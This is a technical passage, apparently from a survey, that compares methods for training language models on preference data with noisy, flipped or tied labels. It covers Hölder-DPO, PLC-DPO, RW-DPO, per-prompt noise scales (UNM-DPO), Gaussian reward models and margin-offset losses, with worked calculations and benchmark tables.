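Liang and colleagues tested the filter with Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts. Pairs with deliberately flipped labels made up 60% of those with the highest ROPO losses, compared with about 34% for DPO. Both losses fall as the margin rises, so they would rank the pairs in the same order if computed from the same model. The improvement must therefore come from the model that ROPO trained, whose margins better separated the flipped pairs from the rest. The filter removes the same share of pairs however many labels are wrong, and they acknowledge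 that this can be too many or too few.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a label's influence to fall to zero as the model's contradiction of it becomes extreme. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses

−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1 + γ),

with γ = 2 by default. Differentiating this with respect to the margin gives a weight of 6p²(1 − p)² on the pair. The next table compares it with the weights under other losses. Only the pattern within each column matters, since multiplying a whole column by a constant is like changing the learning rate.

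| Model's probability for the reported label | DPO | Exact likelihood, 20% flips | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO are not redescending. The exact likelihood, which they don't analyse, is redescending because its weight also falls to zero. It uses one flip rate for the whole dataset, so even a correction with a single rate can reduce the influence of suspect labels. ROPO's weight falls too, but levels off at 0.25.

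With γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's losses for a label and for its reverse always add up to −1, so uniform flips don't change which preference minimises the loss. However, as with ROPO's second term, the minimum is at a 100% preference for the majority's choice.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are flips. For γ = 2, the estimate simplifies to

1 − (mean of p) · (mean of p²) / (mean of p³).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 100% and every flip 0%, this is exactly the share of flips. The method then marks that share of the dataset as mislabelled, starting with the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability. The theory assumes that a correct model would give almost no probability to any flipped label, which can't be true for close pairs.

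The estimate also counts ordinary minority choices. If every pair has a true preference of 90%, no labels flip, and the model's probabilities are exactly right, the formula still gives an estimate of 9%. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset are wrong, but this figure probably includes many close calls. The marked pairs they inspected often had a prompt that a model should refuse and two responses that both supplied the information.

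### Absorbing or reversing the error

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, gives each pair its own adjustable shift. Luo and colleagues describe it as an addition to the margin with a penalty proportional to its size. For a shift s of at least zero, this gives the loss

−log σ(m + s) + λs.

If the model already gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ, the best shift is zero. Otherwise the shift raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ, and the pair has a weight of λ. With λ = 0.3, every label to which the model gives a probability below 70% has a weight of 0.3. The shift offsets most of the disagreement between the model and the label, but the label's weight stays the same however implausible the label is. This is why Luo and colleagues say that the penalty biases the result. They also note that R3M's theory requires the share of flipped labels to shrink towards zero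 as the dataset grows.

Other methods put part of a pair's weight on the opposite label. RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues in 2026, calculates how likely each direction of the preference is and divides the weight between the reported label and its reverse. In the earlier example with a model probability of 10% and a flip rate of 20%, the standard form of this calculation puts 31% of the weight on the loss for the reported label and 69% on the loss for the reversed one. The pair's net weight is then 0.31 · 0.9 − 0.69 · 0.1 = 0.21, the same as under the exact likelihood. Splitting labels in this way therefore gives the same update as the exact likelihood, as long as the flip rate is the same.

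Another method, wDPO, combines sparse label corrections with capped losses. Once a pair's loss reaches its cap, it doesn't increase even if the model's margin contradicts the label more strongly, so the pair no longer changes the model.

### PLC-DPO

A method with only two directions has to treat a near tie as either correct or flipped. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where PLC stands for posterior label correction, instead divides each pair between three states: clean, flip and tie.

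Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the implicit reward margin m of every pair in the batch.
2. Update a running mean and standard deviation of the margins, and let z be the pair's distance from the mean in standard deviations.
3. Give each state a score. The clean state gets log k₁ + z/0.55, the flip state log k₂ − z/0.55, and the tie state log k₃ − |z|/1.15. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ are starting weights for the three states.
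4. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum, which gives three shares that add up to one.
5. Mix three losses in these proportions: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flip, and log(1 + e^|m|) for tie. The tie loss is lowest when the margin is zero.
6. Average the result with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture gets a weight of up to 0.85, depending on how large the largest share is, and DPO gets the rest.

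The numbers are the default settings. The shares are held fixed when the model is updated, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by changing which state a pair belongs to.

The paper's list of settings omits the starting weights, so the next table uses assumed weights of 80% for clean and 10% each for flip and tie. It shows how the final loss is divided, including the part that always goes to DPO.

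| Standardised margin z | Reported label | Reversed label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0 | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| −1 | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| −2 | 16% | 83% | 0% |

Because z measures how many standard deviations a pair's margin is above or below the average, it can be negative even when the model agrees with the label. Suppose the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.8. A pair with a margin of 0.2 then has z = −1. The model slightly favours the reported winner, but nearly half of the loss supports the other response.

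This may explain how PLC-DPO treats real ties. Cho and colleagues applied a trained model to pairs whose responses had identical scores. The average tie share was only slightly higher for these pairs than for ordinary ones (9.4% versus 8.4%), but the flip share differed more (19.4% versus 12.7%). A pair of equally good responses should have a margin near zero, which is below average if the model agrees with most labels, so the formula treats the pair as a possible flip.

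The tie share rises only slightly with human disagreement. In MultiPref it averaged 8.1% for pairs with unanimous annotators, 9.0% for pairs with some disagreement, and 10.0% for pairs that annotators most often called ties.

### RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues' method, reliability-weighted DPO or RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the reported label is then

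w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p).

This is the earlier flip formula with a flip rate of 1 − w. FA-DPO calculates this rate from features shared across pairs, but RW-DPO fits a separate weight to every pair. Without a restriction on the weights, the best fit would set w to zero for every label that the model gives a probability below 50%, so every label that disagrees with the model would be treated as flipped.

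RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for lowering a weight. With u = −log w, the penalty is

- λu − u²/(2a) while u is at most aλ
- aλ²/2 beyond that.

At full trust, u = 0 and the penalty is zero. The penalty rises most steeply there, so a pair keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly conflicts with its label. The penalty flattens as u increases, which limits the penalty for reversing a label completely.

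The user sets two numbers, the cut c and the saturation weight. The cut is how far on the wrong side of zero a margin must be before its weight falls, and the saturation weight is the point at which the penalty becomes flat. They determine the constants λ = e^c − 1 and a = −log(saturation weight)/λ.

Training starts with ordinary DPO and all weights at 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation to get z. The estimate is 1.48 times the median distance from the median, so a few extreme margins barely affect it. Unlike PLC-DPO, the method doesn't subtract the average.
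2. Calculate the current slope of the penalty, k = λ + log(w)/a, or zero if this is negative.
3. Set w to 1 if z is zero or higher. Otherwise set it to [ k/(1 + k) ] / ( 1 − e^(−|z|) ), or to 1 if that is smaller.
4. Update the language model with the exact likelihood, using 1 − w as each pair's flip rate.

Take a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, so that λ = 1.72 and a = 0.70. Suppose a pair's margin is two robust standard deviations on the wrong side, so z = −2. In the first pass w is 1 and k equals λ. The new weight is

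(1.72 / 2.72) / (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.63 / 0.86 = 0.73.

The lower weight reduces the slope k to 1.27. If the margin stays the same, the second pass gives a weight of 0.56/0.86, or 0.65, and the third gives 0.61. The weight falls below one half in the tenth pass, and from then on the pair supports the opposite label. The weight reaches zero in the eighteenth pass.

A pair with z = −1.5 would settle at a weight of 0.71 instead. With these settings, only pairs more than 1.87 standard deviations on the wrong side end up reversed. In real training the margin also changes between passes. A pair with less influence does less to keep the model in agreement with its label, so the margin can move further in the wrong direction.

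Luo and colleagues used more cautious settings for language models, with a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. With these settings, no weight can fall below 0.54, and a label at that weight has almost no effect on training. RW-DPO can correct labels in principle, but in these experiments it only reduced their influence and never reversed them.

### Why the methods standardise margins and start with a warm-up

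Margins tend to grow during training, so a fixed threshold would mark more and more labels as suspect. If every margin doubled, a pair at −0.6 would move to −1.2 and cross a threshold of −1, even though its position relative to the other pairs had not changed. Luo and colleagues point out that the correction makes this worse, because removing contradictory labels lets the remaining margins grow faster. Standardising the margins adjusts for this growth and also removes the effect of β, the strength of the penalty in DPO, which multiplies every margin.

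But standardising also discards the scale of the margins. If their standard deviation is 0.1, a pair with z = −2 has a margin of −0.2. The model then gives the label a 45% probability, which is only weak evidence against it. With a 20% flip rate, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of a flip only to 23%. RW-DPO instead treats z as the margin, which corresponds to a 12% probability for the label. A standardised method can therefore flag labels as suspect in any dataset, even one without flips.

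The warm-up is necessary because every DPO margin starts at zero. Early margins depend heavily on which pairs the model has already trained on, and corrections based on them could make those chance effects permanent. Both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use plain DPO for the first 7% of training on language models. PLC-DPO then increases its corrections gradually, so the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction.

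As with FA-DPO, a warm-up can also be too long, letting the model memorise wrong labels. Liang and colleagues saw the losses of flipped and correct labels move closer together as DPO training continued. The length doesn't seem to need to be exact, however, since extending PLC-DPO's warm-up from 7% to 30% barely changed how well the method identified flips.

### Self-confirmation

The main objection to all these methods is self-confirmation. A biased model will classify the labels that contradict its bias as mistakes. Down-weighting or flipping those labels strengthens the bias, and the model makes the next round of corrections with even more confidence.

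The earlier reward model that wrongly learned to reward length, with a weight of 1.43 on quality and 0.77 on length, shows how this can happen. Suppose one response is one point higher in quality than another but four units shorter. The model's margin for the correct label is 1.43 − 4 · 0.77 = −1.65, so it gives that label only a 16% chance. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, applying Bayes' rule to the model's estimate leads to the wrong conclusion that the label is probably a flip. DPO would give the pair a weight of 0.84 and push the model away from its mistake. A correction based on the margin weakens or reverses that push.

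The same could happen to people with minority tastes. If most annotators prefer detailed answers and the model learns this preference, correct labels from people who prefer short answers will look like errors.

Cho and colleagues list several safeguards: the frozen reference model, fixed shares within each update, standardised margins, the warm-up, and smaller corrections for pairs without a clear state. These make the corrections slower and more stable, but none supplies independent evidence about a label. The reference model helps only partly. Implicit rewards are measured relative to it, so any bias toward long answers that it already had doesn't affect the margins, but a bias learned from the preference labels does.

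The researchers also checked whether the flip share identifies wrong labels. They flipped 20% of the labels at random and measured the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUROC was 0.731, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average flip share was 47% for flipped labels and 20% for unflipped ones. Because unflipped labels were four times as common, they still received about 62% of the total flip share, though some of them may have been wrong already.

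In another check, the flip share predicted, with an AUROC of 0.779, which of 8,000 unmodified labels a separate reward model disagreed with. This is better evidence against self-confirmation, because the reward model came from a different training run. But two models can share a bias, such as favouring long answers, and then both will score a label for a short answer as wrong.

Cho and colleagues report less favourable results from a test they call hard-pair corruption. The AUROC was 0.493 at a flip rate of 20%, no better than guessing, and 0.293 at 5%. At the 5% rate, flipped labels had an average flip share of 7%, compared with 28% for the rest, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. The model's preferences may already have contradicted the original labels on many hard pairs, in which case flipping those labels made them match. Cho and colleagues don't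 reconcile these results with the figure of 0.731.

Luo and colleagues also found no sign that PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs more often than others. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two epochs, or passes through the data, with flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped pairs matched the flip rate each time, as random corrections would. For RW-DPO, the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%. However, the comparison favours RW-DPO because Luo and colleagues recorded its weights during training but recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which had more time to memorise the flips.

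RW-DPO's flags were far from accurate. With 20% of the labels flipped, it lowered the weight of 31% of the flipped labels and 11% of the others. Since there were many more unflipped labels, they made up 60% of those it flagged.

In their tests on language models, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only at random. Random errors don't favour any particular kind of response, so they are the least likely to teach the model a consistent bias. A better test of self-confirmation would tie the flips to a feature such as response length.

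In simulations with a linear reward model, Luo and colleagues flipped labels more often when a feature unrelated to the true preference was high. The angle between the learned weights and the true ones was 9° with correct labels. At a flip rate of 10%, it was 16° for DPO and 14° for RW-DPO. At 20% it was 24° and 22°, and at 40% it was more than 58° for both. When flips were rare, RW-DPO removed some of the bias, but less than a third, even though the researchers tuned its settings on clean labels.

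### What RW-DPO's theorem requires

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can find the right preferences when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The theorem covers models whose margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. As the number of pairs n grows, the direction of the learned feature weights approaches the true direction, and the average error in the reliability weights shrinks towards zero. The method eventually reverses nearly all flipped labels.

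The proof doesn't require the flips to be random, and they can depend on the features. But the initial fit must point in the right direction, with an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Luo and colleagues expect DPO to provide such a fit if flips are independent of the features and the features are spread evenly in all directions. This condition can fail in the earlier case, where flips follow a second criterion such as length.

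The theorem also doesn't show that repeated corrections improve the direction. Its bound on the error grows at least threefold with each pass, so the result covers only a fixed number of passes. It guarantees that a good starting point stays good while the method identifies flips, but not that the method can repair a bad one.

Other conditions make the theorem hard to apply to real preferences. The typical true margin must grow faster than log n, because of the limit on detecting flips described earlier, so in a large dataset almost every comparison has to be obvious. The cut must also shrink towards zero, and none of the settings Luo and colleagues report is small enough. A separate result gives error bounds for a fixed cut if the method repeats the weight update until the weights settle. This result covers the settings in the worked example but not the language-model experiments, where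 suspect labels kept weights above one half.

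## Can the noise scale differ between prompts and responses?

The methods so far treat an unreliable label as a possible flip. Another approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model's own explanation of mistakes, which is that annotators' impressions contain random errors, but lets those errors be larger for some pairs than for others. If the errors on prompt x have a noise scale q(x) and the true reward gap is Δ, the model becomes

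P(first chosen) = σ( Δ / q(x) ).

This is a heteroscedastic Bradley–Terry model. A larger scale pulls preferences towards 50%, but a wide enough gap in scores still brings them close to 100%. A 20% flip rate caps them at 80%, however wide the gap. A scale therefore suits prompts where quality is hard to judge but a terrible answer still loses, while a flip rate suits mistakes that happen even when the choice is obvious.

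The two also treat contradictions differently in training. With a margin m and a scale q, the loss is −log σ(m/q), and the weight on the pair is

(1/q) · ( 1 − σ(m/q) ).

The table compares this weight with the weight under the exact likelihood.

| Margin | Scale of 1 (DPO) | Scale of 2 | Scale of 1 with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
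| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When a label strongly contradicts the model's prediction, a flip rate removes almost all of the label's influence on training. A noise scale of 2 removes only about half, so a larger scale offers little protection against isolated gross errors.

A larger scale also raises the margin the model eventually learns. If 75% of a large number of labels favour one response, the learned margin is 1.1 with a scale of 1 and 2.2 with a scale of 2. The larger margin is correct if noise has hidden a large gap between the responses. If the scale is too high, the model learns too strong a preference, as it does when the assumed flip rate is too high.

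### Scales for annotators, prompts and responses

The idea that reliability varies came from crowdsourcing, where the obvious source of variation is the person. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT, which combines comparisons from many workers into one ranking while estimating each worker's reliability. Crowd-BT gives each worker a flip rate, the probability that they report the opposite of the Bradley–Terry choice.

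In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) give each annotator a noise scale instead. Their model multiplies the reward gap by a precision γ, which is 1 divided by the scale. A negative γ describes someone who reliably reports the reverse of the true order. They argue that using a noise scale extends random utility theory more naturally, because it changes only the size of the errors in people's impressions. Their model also covers rankings of three or more items, to which Crowd-BT doesn't easily extend. Their method ranked English texts by difficulty and countries by population better than earlier methods did. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses the same model to combine couriers' judgements of how hard delivery routes are.

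These tasks have right answers, or nearly right ones, but in matters of taste a noise scale for each annotator can be misleading, because someone with unusual but perfectly consistent preferences looks noisy. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, therefore model each person's utility for an item as a shared consensus plus personal deviations. They use Gaussian processes, which predict an item's utility from the utilities of similar items and track the uncertainty. They fix the size of the noise and let the scale of the utilities vary instead, which has the same effect because only the ratio of utilities to noise matters. In their experiments, modelling personal tastes also improved predictions of the consensus.

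Estimating a noise scale for each annotator requires records of who labelled what, which many preference datasets don't include. UNM-DPO (uncertainty-normalized margin DPO), which Khorasani and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each prompt a scale instead. The reasoning is that judgements of any two answers are less certain when the request is vague or difficult.

Gaussian reward models go further and give each response its own noise. They use Thurstone's formula from earlier, but a neural network predicts both the mean reward r and the standard deviation s of every response:

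P(first chosen) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ).

Suppose the means differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the better response wins 92% of the time. If one is 2 instead, it wins only 69%. A blunt joke that some people love and others hate might have a large s.

### Why comparisons alone can't fix the scale

A reward gap of 1.1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 2.2 with a scale of 2 both give a preference of 75%. Even unlimited labels can't distinguish the two explanations, because multiplying the rewards and the scale by the same factor changes no choice probability. This ambiguity is harmless if one scale holds for the whole dataset, but when scales vary, the factor determines which preferences count as strong.

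Differences in noise scale between annotators are a mild problem, because the relative scales can be estimated from pairs that both annotators judge. If two people judge the same pairs many times and one person's log-odds are always half as large as the other's, the first person's scale must be twice as large. Prompts have no such overlap, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts. Khorasani and colleagues point out that the unknown factor can therefore be different for every prompt. The same labels could come from a strong preference on a noisy prompt or a weak preference on a clear one.

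In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for Gaussian reward models. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. When they trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not separated quality from uncertainty. They also cite Evan Frick's 2025 thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, which found Gaussian models about as good as Bradley–Terry models, but no better.

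A neural network can't give every prompt an arbitrary scale factor, since similar prompts get similar outputs. This makes the fitted scales smoother but doesn't make them correct. Determining the scale requires some information in units of reward, not just which response was chosen in each pair.

### Preference strength as a yardstick

Annotators' ratings of how much better a response is could provide this information. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, suggest response times and agreement between annotators as substitutes where nobody recorded the strength. UNM-DPO uses the ratings in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which run from 1 to 3, and turns a strength of k into a target margin of k. There are two ways to combine the target with the scale:

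- whole-residual: −log σ( (m − k) / q )
- advantage-only: −log σ( m/q − k ).

For a pair with a strength of 2 on a prompt with a scale of 2, the target in the whole-residual version is a margin above 2, and the scale only changes how sharply the loss responds to a shortfall. In the advantage-only version, the target is a margin above 4, because that version measures strength relative to the noise. The choice between them depends on whether annotators use "much better" to mean a large difference in quality or a difference that is large compared with their own uncertainty. Only the first meaning helps to determine the scale, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which one applies.

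Their theorem is about the whole-residual version. If the score t = (Δ − k)/q and the target k are known for every comparison on one prompt, they determine q and the reward gaps Δ, unless each response can be assigned a number so that every target equals the winner's number minus the loser's. If such numbers exist, different values of q can produce the same scores with different rewards, so the scale is not determined.

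With a single pair, such numbers always exist, because we can assign k to the winner and zero to the loser. A target of 2 and a score of −0.5 fit both a gap of 1.5 with a scale of 1 and a gap of 1 with a scale of 2.

Three responses can be enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a target of 1. The gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C must equal the gap between A and C, so adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels all the rewards:

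t(A,B) + t(B,C) − t(A,C) = −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q.

If the left side is −0.5, the scale is 2. With targets of 1, 1 and 2, the right side would be zero and the scale would remain unknown. Two different strengths recorded for the same pair also determine the scale, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the reward gap.

Real datasets almost never meet this condition. In the HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, and none qualifies. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts qualify. Even for those, the theorem needs the exact scores, which the recorded choices and strengths don't supply. The theorem explains why a separate scale for each prompt won't work, but it doesn't justify the scales that UNM-DPO learns.

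### How UNM-DPO learns its scales

UNM-DPO pools the evidence by making the scale a function of the prompt's content. Training has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models. Each pilot leaves out one group and uses DPO with the strength targets and a scale of 1.
2. For every pair, calculate the implicit reward margin m under the pilot that has not seen its prompt.
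3. Train a small network to predict q from a compressed, 64-number summary of the prompt. The network minimises the whole-residual loss with the pilots' margins held fixed, plus a small penalty, 0.01 · (log q)². It can only return scales between 1/2 and 2, and their geometric mean over the training prompts has to be 1.
4. Freeze the network and train the final language model with either version of the loss.

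Held-out pilots remove one weakness of methods that judge labels by the model's own margin, because a pilot can't have memorised a label on a prompt it never trained on. But it can still share a bias with the rest of the data, such as a bias toward long answers.

The network raises q where the pilot's margin falls short of the strength target. With a shortfall of 1, for instance, raising the scale from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.97. Where the margin exceeds the target, a smaller scale lowers the loss. The learned scale thus reflects how far the pilots fall short of the annotators' ratings on similar prompts. A shortfall can come from noisy labels, but also from a subject the pilots have not learned well.

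Without the fixed average, the network can lower the loss by shifting all the scales in the same direction. In an earlier version that trained the scale and the language model together, most margins were below their targets, and the scales rose to an average of 1.99, just below the limit of 2. Fixing the average prevents this, but it can produce different scales for prompts that are equally noisy. Khorasani and colleagues show that when the margins of two prompts both exceed their targets by 0.55, raising one scale and lowering the other reduces the loss.

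Response length can distort the scales too. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so margins vary more on prompts whose responses vary more in length. In a simplified case with two prompts, the researchers prove that the fit gives a larger scale to the prompt with more variable lengths, even though the strengths and the margins per token are identical. Their final method, ULNM-DPO, uses the whole-residual loss and divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, both when fitting the scale and when training the language model.

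### What the learned scale adds

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 and used a separate reward model, Skywork, to compare its responses with those of the same model trained with plain DPO. They chose the length-normalised version after seeing results on 400 prompts, then tested it on 800 others. They also ran AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. A statistical adjustment removes the effect of length.

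The table separates the ingredients. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Method | Strength targets | Length normalisation | Learned scale | Against DPO, 400 prompts | Against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| DPO with targets | yes | no | no | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | yes | no | yes | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
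| ULNM-DPO with scale fixed at 1 | yes | yes | no | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| ULNM-DPO | yes | yes | yes | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

Without length normalisation, the learned scale adds about one point on each test. With normalisation, it adds six points on the 400 prompts, almost nine on the 800 and nearly four on AlpacaEval. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the model with learned scales beat the one with a fixed scale 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Its answers were slightly shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

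These results are good evidence that this training procedure helped, but they come from a single training run per method, and the intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. The methods also didn't use equal amounts of compute, since the final model took 150 training updates and the five pilots took another 1,133. The small gain without length normalisation may be an underestimate, because that version used scales from a smaller model.

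Without length normalisation, the learned scale helped more on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The win rate against DPO on the 800 prompts was 50.6% with strength targets alone and 55.9% with the whole-residual UNM-DPO. ULNM-DPO reached 61.5%, but it's unclear how much of that came from the learned scale because there is no fixed-scale version at this size. On 224 prompts from HelpSteer2, ULNM-DPO won 64.7% of the time, and SimPO, which normalises for length but uses neither strength ratings nor a learned scale, won 63.0%.

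The gains may not come from measuring noise. The researchers trained a network to predict from the prompt alone how much annotators disagree about a pair, then converted its predictions into scales. On held-out prompts, the predictions barely correlated with the actual disagreement (0.015). Yet the 1B model trained with these scales won 54.4% of the time against DPO on the 800 prompts, and 55.1% with a different random seed, close to the 55.9% for UNM-DPO.

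So a scale can apparently help without tracking disagreement. It might help by changing how strongly different subjects influence training, or part of the gain might be variation between training runs. Shuffling the learned scales among prompts and retraining would test whether the benefit depends on matching each scale to its prompt.

### Two quality thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues fix the scale of a Gaussian reward model with a different kind of label. For each response, they ask whether its quality passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one, which amounts to grading it as bad, normal or good. If a response has mean r and standard deviation s, it passes a threshold τ with probability

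Φ( (r − τ) / s ).

Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. The normal distribution turns these into distances of 1 and 0 standard deviations, so

(r − 0)/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0.

The second equation gives r = 1, and the first then gives s = 1. If the response passed the lower threshold only 69% of the time, the distance would be 0.5 and s would be 2, with the same mean. One threshold would not be enough to determine r and s, since many combinations of them give the same probability of passing it.

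The researchers train one network on both the comparisons and the three grades. For the comparisons, it learns from the share of annotators who chose each response instead of a single majority label. The loss for the grades has a weight of 0.1. They prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true values as the data grow, at a rate limited by the smaller dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses coarse quality grades, but predicts a probability for each reward category instead of a mean and a standard deviation.

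The proof assumes that the grades and the comparisons reflect the same random impressions. In a simulation where this was true, the model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, and it outperformed an ordinary Gaussian model even when 40% of the grades were wrong.

In the experiments on real data, however, the grades came from AI. The researchers scored each response with either the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 model and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each judge gave a response one score, so the response either passed a threshold or failed it. A network that predicted those scores perfectly would fit the grades with no spread, however much people disagreed about the response. The fitted standard deviation therefore mixes human disagreement with the network's uncertainty about the judge's score.

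The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes on datasets with split votes. The votes came from people in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from ten reward models in PersonalLLM. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on vote shares on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Two thresholds, Skywork | Two thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
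|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

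A Gaussian model without thresholds beat Bradley–Terry in four of these eight settings and lost in the other four, consistent with Frick's result. Adding thresholds helped a lot on MultiPref but made little difference on PersonalLLM or for the largest model on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the 8B models with Skywork thresholds were only about one point more accurate than Bradley–Terry.

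The gains may have little to do with the standard deviations. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the trained models, so its grades add information about which responses are good. A Bradley–Terry model might improve just as much if it also learned from those grades, but the comparison doesn't include one. However, three of the models in the table that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades scored higher than its 81.7%, so they did more than copy the judge.

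Selecting responses tests the predicted standard deviation more directly. The researchers had a 1B language model generate up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, used their reward model to pick one, and scored the choice with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. They compared ranking by the mean with ranking by a lower quantile of the predicted reward, such as the 16th percentile. That percentile is roughly r − s, so for a response with a mean of 1, it is about 0 if the standard deviation is 1 and about −1 if the standard deviation is 2. Responses picked by lower quantiles scored higher on average than those picked by the mean, so the predicted standard deviation helped show which high scores to distrust.

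## Do per-pair confidence weights measure annotator noise or model ignorance?

Many methods use the gap between a pair's two scores as a measure of confidence instead of estimating noise separately. The scores may come from human ratings, a reward model, a small helper model or the model being trained. The methods turn the gap into a target margin, a weight or a temperature for each pair. A large gap raises a pair's influence in some methods and lowers it in others.

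### Target margins from the strength of a preference

The idea goes back to Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), Meta's researchers turned annotators' ratings of preference strength into target margins for their reward models. This made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses.

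*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), by Afra Amini, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell, brought the idea to DPO under the name ODPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss for one pair as

−log σ( m − k ), where k = α · f( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) ).

Here m is the implicit reward margin, f is any increasing function, and α sets the size of the targets. With α = 0, the method is DPO.

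The weight on a pair is 1 − σ(m − k), where m is the learned margin and k is the target, so a larger target gives the pair more influence. At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.50 without a target and 0.88 with a target of 2. With many labels, the learned margin is the true gap plus k. With a target of 2, a preference of 90% would become 98.5%, so the model's probabilities no longer match how often people choose each response. A wrong label with a high recorded strength also does more harm than it would under DPO.

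In a summarization test, the researchers set the offsets using scores people had given each summary. ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across several sampling temperatures.

Ratings have a weakness, which is that two annotators may agree on the winner but use the scale differently. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ask a simpler question: which of two preferences is stronger? Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the loss

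−log σ( m_strong − m_weak ).

The method uses the margin of the weaker preference as the target for the stronger one, holding it fixed during the update and keeping it between zero and a chosen maximum. Only the pair with the stronger preference changes the model. With random matching and twice as many comparisons as pairs, each pair appears in four comparisons on average. A pair stronger than 90% of the others then contributes about 3.6 updates, and one stronger than only 10% contributes about 0.4.

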